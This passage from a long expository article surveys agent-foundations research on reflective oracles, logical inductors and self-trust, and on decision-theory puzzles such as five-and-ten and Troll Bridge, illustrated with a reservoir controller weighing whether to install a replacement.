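*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies the same fixed-point idea to what programs output. It begins with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. They cannot both predict correctly, because the first would then choose to match and the second would choose to differ. If each tries to simulate the other, neither ever finishes.

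A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that may toss coins and may consult that same oracle. We query it with a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a fraction p, to find out whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. An oracle that reports whether ordinary programs halt doesn't help, because it cannot in general predict programs that consult it.

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
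- If the probability is below p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above p = 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If that probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always output 0, which is a contradiction. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always output 1, which is also a contradiction. So the probability must be exactly 1/2, and the oracle must answer yes with probability 1/2. If the program asks with p = 0.3, it outputs 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.7.

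Fallenstein and her co-authors use an infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem to prove that one oracle can satisfy these rules for every query at once. A proposal now assigns a probability to each of the oracle's answers and each program's output, and the rules for running a program link these probabilities step by step. Their result also covers programs that might run forever. For those, the oracle may answer as if the probability of running forever were split between the two outputs in any proportion.

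Game theory gives a more elementary proof for some finite sets of queries. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues consider n queries whose programs each consult the oracle at most B times, and only about one another. They construct a game with n(2B + 1) players in which any Nash equilibrium gives suitable odds for the oracle's answers.

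### Agents whose hypotheses contain themselves

A controller with a reflective oracle can compare actions whose consequences depend on other agents like itself. Suppose its choice is whether to install the replacement. It writes a program E that runs its model of the world once with the replacement and once without, obtaining utilities u₁ and u₀ between 0 and 1. E then outputs 1 with probability

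(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2.

The controller asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and installs the replacement if the answer is yes. If installing is worth 0.8 on average and not installing is worth 0.6, E outputs 1 with probability 0.6, so the answer is yes. If the two are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is fine.

The model can begin by sampling a hypothesis from the controller's prior, so the controller does not need to know which world it is in. A hypothesis may include the replacement, other agents and the controller itself. This does not cause an infinite regress, because each agent makes one call to the oracle and stops. When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, each chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

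An agent that learns from experience also needs a *grain of truth*, meaning a prior that gives the true hypothesis a positive probability. The agent's predictions then converge to the truth. Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor, the standard ideal of such learning, considers every computable hypothesis and favours those with short programs. But the predictor is not computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world containing a predictor like itself.

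Adding the missing hypothesis is not enough. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, using an example with two agents. If we add the first agent's behaviour to the second agent's hypotheses, the second may behave differently. We then have to add this new behaviour to the first agent's hypotheses, but that may change how the first agent behaves, and so on. A reflective oracle avoids this cycle because the hypotheses of a predictor that uses it include every program with access to the oracle, and the predictor is itself such a program.

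No ordinary program can do exactly what these agents do, but some can approach it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives strategies with a grain of truth that are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge to such a strategy, though it may never be able to compute how close its current guess is. Some of these strategies converge to a near-Nash equilibrium even when the players don't know the rules of the game at first.

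Meulemans and colleagues extend the idea by having the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent. This changes how it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The agents in *Reflective Oracles* follow causal decision theory, so they treat the copy's move as fixed and defect. An agent that predicts both moves together takes its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it cooperates.

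Meulemans and colleagues also introduce a different oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*. Instead of answering questions about arbitrary programs, it answers whether one particular predictor, given the history so far, gives the next bit a probability greater than p. The predictor averages over programs that consult the oracle, so the definition is again circular, but they prove that a solution exists. The new oracle leaves out the probability that a program runs forever, whereas a reflective oracle may assign it arbitrarily to either output. However, all the agents must share one prior, and each may consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action. The agents can therefore plan only a finite number of steps ahead, and only approximately.

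For both oracles, Meulemans and colleagues construct agents that have themselves among their hypotheses. If the agents with the new oracle plan further ahead and more accurately over time, each one's strategy becomes nearly the best available given its own beliefs. This can fail for an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead and relies on predictions of its own behaviour after that. Such an agent may predict its later choices correctly even when those choices are poor. Meulemans and colleagues construct an environment, and a way of measuring the simplicity of hypotheses, for which the agent never settles on the best response given its beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth. The result holds for every oracle and refutes an earlier conjecture that only exotic sets of hypotheses would cause this problem.

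Reflective oracles also fail the button test. In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each day has a program that outputs 1 if that day's agent presses the button and otherwise copies the output of the next day's program. Each agent asks the oracle about the next day's program with p = 1, and presses if the answer is no.

1. Suppose that on some day the program outputs 1 with a probability below 1. Then so does the next day's program, since the first would otherwise have copied a 1.
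2. The oracle therefore answers no, and the agent presses the button.
3. That day's program then outputs 1 for certain, which contradicts line 1.

So every day's program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1. The oracle may therefore answer yes every day, and then nobody ever presses the button. One reader of the post found it hard to worry about this, because many ways of reasoning go wrong when an agent can wait forever. Another pointed out that the button does get pressed if the line of agents has to end.

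### Looking up what a successor will do

The Vingean principle is meant for a controller that has no time to test everything its replacement might do. A controller with a reflective oracle doesn't need the principle. It can use the oracle to check whether its replacement would open each gate at every water-level reading, so it doesn't need to trust the replacement.

The same is true of a controller with the coherent assignment P. If the replacement is an ordinary program that always halts, the base theory proves what it does at each water level. P therefore gives "the replacement opens gate 3 at this level" a probability of 1 or 0 without any test runs. Only sentences that the base theory cannot settle can have a probability between 0 and 1.

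A controller with a deadline needs probabilities that a program can compute, such as those of a logical inductor.

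## How can a bounded reasoner learn to predict and trust its own later beliefs?

A logical inductor is a program that assigns a probability to every sentence and revises these probabilities each day as it computes. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. They require only that no efficient trading program can make unlimited money from these prices at limited risk. The results about self-knowledge and self-trust all follow from this condition.

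In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) explains why an agent might want such prices when it deals with another program. FairBot either finds its proof within the limit or doesn't, but an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence before any proof is available, as the reservoir controller does every evening.

### A market in sentences

Each day, a slow prover gives the reasoner a finite list of theorems that includes everything on the previous day's list. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

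The market sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence on every day. Pₙ(φ) = 0.72 means that anyone can buy or sell shares in φ on day n for 72 cents each.

A trader is a program that takes the day number n and produces orders to buy and sell. It is efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in n, such as n². Its orders can depend on all prices through day n, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't cause a jump in an order.

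PA can neither prove nor disprove some of these sentences, so some shares will never pay out. We therefore value a trader's cash and shares in every *plausible world*. A plausible world is a way of labelling sentences true or false that obeys Boolean logic and agrees with what the slow prover has published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed amount in any plausible world but grows without limit in some of them. A market that no efficient trader exploits is a *logical inductor*.

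A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the slow prover outputs "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices never moved, the trader could repeat this forever.

In the classical Dutch book argument, a bookmaker could show that a bettor was irrational by knowing a single logical fact that the bettor didn't, but here the bookmaker must be an efficient program and must keep winning.

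### How the algorithm finds the prices

Today's orders depend on today's prices, and the algorithm has to choose prices that withstand those orders. Consider the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, there would be no price at which it didn't trade. But if its orders must change continuously with the price, a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

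The algorithm uses this as follows.

1. Take a single trader and any list of prices. For each sentence, add to its price the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtract the number it would sell, and cut the result off at 0 and 1. Since the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world.
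2. Those exact prices may not be fractions. The algorithm therefore tries one list of fractions after another until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Over all days together, the trader gains at most $1.
3. To handle every efficient trader at once, list them all and give each one a budget of $1, a second copy a budget of $2, and so on. Shrink any trade that could exceed its budget. Then merge all the copies into one large trader, in which trader number k with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The weighted losses can't add up to more than $2, so if any efficient trader exploited the market, the merged one would too.
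4. Each day, set prices against the merged trader as in step 2. It never gains more than $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

All of this is computable, unlike the coherent assignment P that Christiano and his co-authors proved to exist.

### Prices that run ahead of the proofs

Let A(n) be the Ackermann function with both inputs equal to n. Its values for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 7 and 61, and A(4) has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. Let sₙ be the sentence "the A(n)th digit of π is a 7". A program can write down s₄ immediately, but no physical computer could work out the digit.

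Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(sₙ) approaches 0.1 if these digits are hard enough to predict, meaning that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an endless series of these sentences that are true more often or less often than one time in ten. If the price kept falling below 8 cents, a trader could buy a share each time it did, as long as the slow prover had settled its previous one. After a thousand purchases, the trader would have paid at most $80 and collected about $100, and its profit would keep growing. The slow prover eventually settles each digit, and the price of that digit's sentence then goes to 0 or 1.

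If every sentence on such a list is a theorem, the price approaches 1:

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1.

This holds for any list φ₁, φ₂, … whose nth sentence a program can write down in time polynomial in n. The results below also concern such lists. For the controller, φₙ might be "on test input n, the replacement never opens gates 3 and 4 together". Suppose this is true for every input, PA can't prove it in general, and the test runs keep getting longer. From some day on, the price of φₙ on day n is above 95 cents, even if that run will take another century. Otherwise a trader could keep buying below 95 cents, wait for each run to finish, and make at least 5 cents each time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy, by their account, came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

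The price of each sentence also converges, because a trader could profit from endless swings by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for theorems, 0 for sentences that the theory refutes, and strictly between 0 and 1 for undecidable sentences.

### Sentences about today's prices

A program computes the prices, so "the price of φ on day n is above 0.7" is a sentence of arithmetic and has a price of its own. The first theorem about self-knowledge says that the market prices such sentences correctly, except near the boundary. For any a and b,

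if a + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ,

where δₙ and εₙ shrink to zero. In words, if today's price of φₙ lies between a and b with a little room to spare, then today's market is nearly certain that it does. Likewise, if the price lies outside the interval by more than δₙ, the market is nearly certain that it isn't inside. This closely resembles the reflection principle of 2013, but for prices that a program can compute.

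The second theorem concerns the theory T that the slow prover uses. If T is consistent, then for any computable function f,

Pₙ("T has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols") → 1.

The market becomes confident that nobody will find a contradiction within any length one can name in advance. As Critch notes in his slides on logical induction, f can even be the Ackermann function. The result follows from the one about lists of theorems, because T can prove each of these sentences by checking every text up to the given length, and the sentences take very little time to write down.

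This alone is unimpressive, because a program that presumed every theory consistent until someone refuted it would do as well. But that program would treat an inconsistent theory as consistent until someone found the contradiction. Given a list of inconsistent theories, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to "theory number n is inconsistent" approaches 1 as n grows, however long the shortest contradictions are.

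By Gödel's theorem, however, T doesn't prove the general sentence "T is consistent", so its price settles strictly between 0 and 1. The slow prover never publishes anything that rules out a nonstandard number coding a contradiction. The same problem affects the controller's own goal. Suppose the town never floods, but T can't prove this. For any computable f, the market becomes nearly certain that the town stays dry for f(n) days, but the price of "the town never floods" settles below 1. The coherent assignment P had a similar gap between the individual cases and the general rule.

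The third theorem deals with sentences about their own price. Choose a fraction p between 0 and 1, and let χₙ be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) < p". Then

Pₙ(χₙ) → p.

These sentences resemble K, to which the coherent assignment P had to give exactly 1/2. With p = 0.8, traders would profit from any price clearly above or below 80 cents, so the price ends up extremely close to 80 cents, and no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. The proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ keeps returning to about 80%, so traders have no bias to exploit.

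Any program that estimates the probability of every sentence, including a logical inductor, must be off by at least 1/2 on some of them. When p = 1/2, the price of χₙ is near 50 cents and its truth value is always 0 or 1, so the market is wrong by about 1/2 every time. The criterion allows these errors because nobody can make unlimited money from them.

### Predicting later prices

The remaining theorems use expected values. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 given by some definition, such as the fraction of test inputs on which the replacement keeps the town dry. On day n, the market's expectation Eₙ(X) is the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n". If the prices on day 4 are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the expectation is 0.6.

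Let f(n) be a day later than n, which a program can identify in time polynomial in f(n). The symbol ≈ means that the difference between two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. Then

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("E_f(n)(Xₙ)").

In words, today's expectation of a quantity equals today's expectation of what the later expectation will be. For a sentence, this becomes

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("P_f(n)(φₙ)"),

so today's price equals the price the market expects later. If the controller expects to be 90% confident on Friday that the dam will hold, it should be about 90% confident now. It may still expect its confidence to change. It could consider 80% and 100% equally likely on Friday, for example, but it can't expect a rise on average.

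The proof compares two assets, a share in φₙ and a share whose value is the price of φₙ on day f(n). By the first theorem about self-knowledge, the market estimates its own current prices accurately on day f(n), so the two assets cost nearly the same that day. If their prices on day n kept differing by 5 cents as n grew, a trader could buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one, and reverse both trades on day f(n) for a profit.

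This equation constrains only averages. The self-trust theorem says what the market should believe *given* that its later price is high:

Eₙ("1(φₙ) · I(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p)") ≳ p · Eₙ("I(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p)").

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short shrinks to zero. I works like a dimmer switch. It is 0 when the later price is at or below p, rises steadily just above p, and soon reaches 1. The left side is roughly the probability that φₙ is true *and* its later price is above p. The right side is p times the probability that its later price is above p. Dividing one by the other gives the rough reading

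P_now(φ given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

Suppose the controller is 30% confident today that the replacement is safe, but thinks there is a 20% chance that next month it will be over 95% confident. It must then assign a probability of at least about 19% (0.95 × 20%) to the replacement being safe *and* its confidence next month being over 95%. As the Vingean principle requires, it can do this without knowing what its reasoning next month will be.

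The cut-off has to be gradual because some sentences refer to their own later prices. Let φₙ be "the price of this sentence on day f(n) is below 50 cents". If we tell the market that the later price will be at least 50 cents, it correctly concludes that φₙ is false. A theorem with a sharp cut-off would be false, because it would require the market to trust its later self in this case. If we say only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the market gives φₙ a probability of about 50%. Garrabrant and colleagues consider trust with a gradual cut-off the better kind, since the present reasoner can still overrule a later one that is caught in a paradox.

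### Why Löb's theorem does not apply

Löb's theorem assumes that T proves "if φ is provable, then φ". The corresponding assumption about prices would be that T proves "if the later price of φ is above 95 cents, then φ". The self-trust theorem doesn't imply this. It compares two of the market's own expectations, and it allows about one in twenty of the sentences with a later price just above 95 cents to be false.

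When φ is 0 = 1, the self-referential sentence ψ in Löb's argument becomes "if the price of ψ on day n is above p, then 0 = 1", which means that the price isn't above p. So ψ is another sentence about its own price. That price approaches p, and nothing follows about 0 = 1.

The self-trust formula also holds for 0 = 1. The market's expected later price for that sentence is near zero, so both sides of the formula are near zero.

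For the controller, this is trust in a later stage of the *same* logical inductor. If the replacement computes its probabilities in some other way, the theorem doesn't apply, and the controller has to judge the replacement's reliability as it would any other program's.

### When a reasoner should not defer to its later beliefs

Philosophers had discussed this kind of trust long before. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle that he called Reflection (unrelated to the 2013 principle, despite the name):

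Pr_now(φ given that Pr_later(φ) = r) = r.

It implies that present belief should equal expected future belief. For an ideal Bayesian who will only ever learn new evidence and update on it, this follows from the laws of probability. If e is something she may observe tomorrow, then

Pr(φ) = Pr(φ given e) · Pr(e) + Pr(φ given not e) · Pr(not e),

so her belief today is already the average of the beliefs she may hold tomorrow.

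The principle fails for people who expect to lose information. In William Talbott's example, someone who has just eaten spaghetti is certain of what she had for dinner. She also knows that in a year she will have forgotten, and will be able to judge only by how often she eats spaghetti. She may expect to be only 10% confident then that she had spaghetti tonight, but that gives her no reason to doubt it now. In David Christensen's example, a drug makes people confident they can fly. Someone about to take it shouldn't conclude that she will probably be able to fly.

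A logical inductor is mostly safe from ordinary forgetting, because the slow prover never withdraws a theorem and the algorithm keeps its whole price history. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor still meets the criterion if we change its prices on finitely many days. We could set every price to zero on day 23, and the prices on day 22 would not have to anticipate it. The self-trust theorem also does not cover a controller whose memory an intruder may overwrite, because if that happened, the later numbers would no longer be the inductor's prices.

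### Leading a mathematician astray with true theorems

Later beliefs also depend on which proofs someone has seen by then. Consider a mathematician whose probabilities are computable and respect Boolean logic. Whenever somebody shows her a theorem, she conditions on its being true. Demski proved that a person who chooses the theorems can push her belief in an undecidable sentence φ up and down forever, without showing her anything false. He called such a mathematician *trollable*. To raise her belief in φ:

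1. Find a sentence ψ that PA refutes but to which she gives a probability of at least 1/2 on the assumption that φ is false.
2. There is always such a ψ. If there weren't, then on that assumption she would give every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2 and every theorem a probability above 1/2. A program could then use her probabilities to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is known to be impossible.
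3. Because PA refutes ψ, "if ψ, then φ" is a theorem. Show her its proof, but don't tell her that ψ is false.
4. She now rules out every case in which ψ is true and φ is false. These made up at least half of the probability that φ is false, so the odds against φ fall by at least half.

If she starts from even odds, ten such theorems make her more than 99.9% confident of φ. Theorems of the form "if ψ, then not φ" then lower her confidence again, and the cycle can repeat. This is why beliefs that simply update on each new theorem can swing wildly.

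A logical inductor's price for φ can't swing forever, whatever order the slow prover uses, because a trader would profit from the swings. But if φ is undecidable, the convergence theorem does not guarantee that the price converges to the same value under two different orders.

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that lets a mathematician do Bayesian updates without being trollable. It uses a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence positive weight. The mathematician imagines drawing sentences at random from μ. She discards a sentence if Boolean logic shows that it contradicts those kept so far, and otherwise keeps it. If the draws continue forever, then for any sentence φ, she eventually keeps either φ or its negation with probability 1. Her probability for φ is the chance that she keeps φ rather than its negation, if the drawing starts with the theorems she has seen already kept.

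Nobody can lead her beliefs around in the same way:

- Until she has seen enough to refute φ, the next sentence kept is φ with a probability of at least μ(φ). Her belief in φ therefore can't fall below μ(φ). Similarly, it can't rise above 1 − μ(not φ) until what she has seen implies φ.
- What happens next depends only on which sentences she has kept, so the order in which they arrived makes no difference.
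- Each new theorem can only remove sentences from the pool of possible draws. The total weight of the pool is 1, so the weight still to be removed shrinks towards zero. The chances for later draws therefore settle, and so does her belief in φ.

She avoids the trap because she updates on the fact that certain sentences have *arrived*, rather than on the fact that they are true. This argument shows that her beliefs are stable, but not that they pick up patterns as a logical inductor's prices do, so she might remain unsure about the replacement's next test run after a thousand similar ones.

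Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, also require that the order of arguments make no difference. They want a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a mathematical question and a set of arguments, which need not be proofs, and returns a best guess. It treats two quantities as independent until an argument connects them. For example, a number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent for x near N, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², which predicts infinitely many such pairs with probability 1.

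The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, also with probability 1, until somebody points out that one of the two numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues accept this. Their probabilities measure only uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that a new argument will overturn the estimate. So, unlike a logical inductor's price, a probability of 1 from such an estimator doesn't forecast its later estimates. Christiano and colleagues also don't expect every valid argument to improve an estimate, so someone could mislead the estimator by choosing which valid arguments to give it. They knew of no estimator that met all six of their conditions.

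### What the criterion does not provide

The theorems about logical inductors describe what happens as n grows without limit, and no program can compute how long one has to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether any φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side, one for a proof of φ and one for a margin ε and a day after the computed one on which the price is at or below 1 − ε. If φ isn't a theorem, its price settles below 1, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches would therefore always finish, which is impossible because no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA. So the controller can't know whether the theorems' guarantees already hold for its prices this evening.

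The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it tries lists of prices by brute force against a growing number of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's predictor, which weighs the advice of many experts and rewards the accurate ones. That predictor is uncomputable, but many practical methods in statistics and machine learning use the same basic idea.

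A logical inductor also doesn't direct its computation toward particular questions. The controller needs a prediction by evening of how the replacement will behave at tonight's water level, but the algorithm spreads its computation over whatever sentences its traders trade.

Even with excellent prices, the controller would still need a rule for turning them into a decision. The sentence "The controller installs the replacement tonight" also has a price. If the market is already almost certain that the controller won't install it, the criterion does little to constrain what the controller should expect to happen if it did.

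## Can knowledge of one's own actions lead to bad choices?

A digit of π stays the same whatever anyone does after learning it. The reservoir controller's action this evening is also a logical fact, but it depends on what the controller decides. If the controller learns at noon what it will do, that knowledge becomes an input to the evening's decision and can change it.

Sometimes an agent can't know what it will choose. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between two options. The first pays 1/2 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. No deterministic, logically omniscient agent can always pick the option worth more, because it would know its own choice. If it knew that it would pick the first, the second would be worth 1, so it would pick the second.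 If it knew that it would pick the second, the second would be worth 0, so it would pick the first.

More often the knowledge is possible but gets in the way. To choose well, an agent has to compare the action it will take with those it won't. *Evidential decision theory* tells it to judge each action by what it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. But if the agent is already certain that it won't take action a, then P(a) = 0 and

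P(outcome given a) = P(outcome and a) / P(a) = 0/0.

An agent that relies on proofs doesn't have to divide by anything, but it can do something worse.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs that can refer to each other's source code. The world pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

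Surprisingly, the agent can find such a proof. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing". The following argument can be carried out in PA.

1. Suppose S is provable. The agent finds a proof that favours the five, so it takes the five.
2. The world pays $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten. A conditional whose "if" part is false counts as true, so the second half of S is also true.
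4. So if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

If the search runs long enough, the agent therefore finds a proof of this kind and takes the five.

Everything the agent has proved is true. "If the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and "if the agent takes the ten, it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason. The fault lies in the agent's code, which treats these conditionals as information about what *would* happen. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. A longer search won't help, because S is true and the search would only confirm it.

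A person who knows she will take the ten may also make strange predictions about taking the five, such as that she would do so only if she had gone blind. This does no harm, because she still ranks the five lower. The agent's absurd prediction is about the better action, so the agent never takes that action and never learns that the prediction is wrong.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) considers an agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses actions according to the agent's prior beliefs. The agent accepts proofs from outside, and if it is given a valid proof that a certain action is best, it takes that action. A malicious supplier can therefore choose the agent's action by giving it a spurious proof, without telling it anything false. The paper credits Fallenstein with first noticing this problem.

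### Actions that never get tried

Using probabilities doesn't prevent this. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considers an agent that uses a logical inductor to estimate what each bill pays if taken, and then takes the bill with the higher estimate. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the inductor's market, and bets that the five pays $5 if taken and that the ten pays nothing if taken. Each bet is conditional, so it is refunded if the agent doesn't take that bill.

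The agent takes the five. The trader's bets on the five were accurate and its bets on the ten are refunded, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The other traders are too poor to move the price much, and they can't get rich by betting on the ten because those bets are always refunded. The agent therefore takes the five forever, even though the market is a logical inductor.

Nobody can make money from an error about an action that never happens, so nothing forces the market to correct it. Readers of Garrabrant's post noted that the error goes away in this example if the market has to respect short proofs, because the world's code gives a short proof that taking the ten pays $10. The difficulty remains when the agent can't prove the consequences of a decision and has to learn them from experience, as the controller must on most evenings.

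If an agent is somewhat uncertain about its own actions, the probabilities conditional on each action are well defined, but they can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong, so it expects going right to be terrible. If that expectation is its only reason for going left, it has made the same mistake as the agent that takes the five.

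### Refusing to know what one will do

An early remedy is the *chicken rule*, which says that if the agent ever proves it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. Suppose PA proved that if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing. PA also proves, from the world's code, that if the agent takes the ten, it gets $10, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent would find this proof and take the ten, which would make the proved statement false. Since PA is sound, it doesn't prove that taking the ten pays nothing, and the agent finds only proofs that give the true payoff.

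The agent could instead look first for a proof that some action pays $10, then for a proof that some action pays $5, and take the first action for which it finds one. In the original design, a misleading proof kept the agent from taking an action, but here the agent takes the action its proof is about, so it gets the payoff it proved if PA is sound. According to a comment on *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, researchers later dropped the chicken rule and reformulated the agent in provability logic, which a computer can decide completely.

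*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses hiding the agent's source code from its own proof search. Line 1 of the argument then fails, because the axioms don't specify what the agent does when it finds a proof. As a commenter observed, this restores a barrier between the agent and the rest of the world. That barrier is a disadvantage whenever the world contains something that resembles the agent. For example, a controller that didn't know its own code couldn't work out that a replacement running the same code would decide as it does.

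### Troll Bridge

Searching from the best payoff down handles the five-and-ten problem, but it fails a harder test. Demski (2019), in *Troll Bridge*, presents a result by Sam Eisenstat as a story about a troll who blows up a bridge if someone crosses it for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. The payoffs are:

| Action | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
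| Stay | 0 | 0 |

The agent looks for a proof in PA that one of its actions yields 10, then for a proof that one of them yields 0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. If it finds none, it stays. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument can be carried out in PA.

1. Suppose B is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
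3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, which together imply that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent does cross, and PA can prove this as well by following the agent's program. So PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if B is provable, B is true. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent also proves that staying yields 0, and if PA is consistent, it finds no proof that crossing yields more. So it stays, although it would have received 10 if it had crossed.

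The controller would face the same choice if it reasoned in PA and its replacement did well exactly when PA is consistent. The controller would conclude that installing the replacement would flood the town.

In this version, Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge *would* blow up. The agent reasons as if its crossing could make PA inconsistent. Demski doesn't object to the decision not to cross, because an agent that acts only on proof can't prove its own consistency and so can't prove the bridge safe.

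### The same argument with probabilities

Demski shows that an evidential agent, which weighs risks, still refuses to cross. It refuses even if it considers PA very likely to be consistent, when a large chance of gaining 10 should outweigh a small chance of losing 10. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes. To avoid dividing by zero, it follows a version of the chicken rule and takes any action to which it assigns probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and stays if the two are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

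1. Suppose B is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of B, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
3. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
4. So if B is provable, B is true, and by Löb's theorem B is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing will result in a value of −10. The size of the loss makes no difference. If the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would still give up a gain of 10 to avoid it. Changing how the agent breaks ties doesn't help either, because a modified troll could punish crossing after a tie.

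A reader objected that a real agent isn't logically omniscient and may never find the proof. Demski replied that the agent only needs to respect the proofs it does find, and cited Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. He conceded that a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof. Demski says an agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, then find the argument and never cross again.

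### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane when put in plain words. In this version, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up. Another commenter defended the agent's apparent control over PA, arguing that a reasoner that can't rule out an inconsistency in its own theory has to allow that acting against its theorems would reveal one.

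Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that moving her queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only bad players put their queens in danger, and that a bad player would bungle the remaining moves, so she doesn't make the move. But she should work out what the move leads to before she decides whether it is a bad player's move. Demski later conceded that a weak player may reasonably treat a foolish-looking move as a sign of more mistakes to come. The reasoning is circular when the move looks foolish only because of the mistakes she expects to follow it.

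A third commenter argued that someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its reasoning is inconsistent, but that the agent shouldn't use that inference to decide whether to step onto the bridge. Demski accepted this distinction.

The defence works fairly well for the agent that acts only on proof, since that agent can't take a calculated risk. It works badly for the agent that uses probabilities, because that agent has no independent evidence that the bridge is dangerous, and its refusal to cross doesn't depend on how likely it thinks an inconsistency is or how bad the explosion would be.

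### Trying every action now and then

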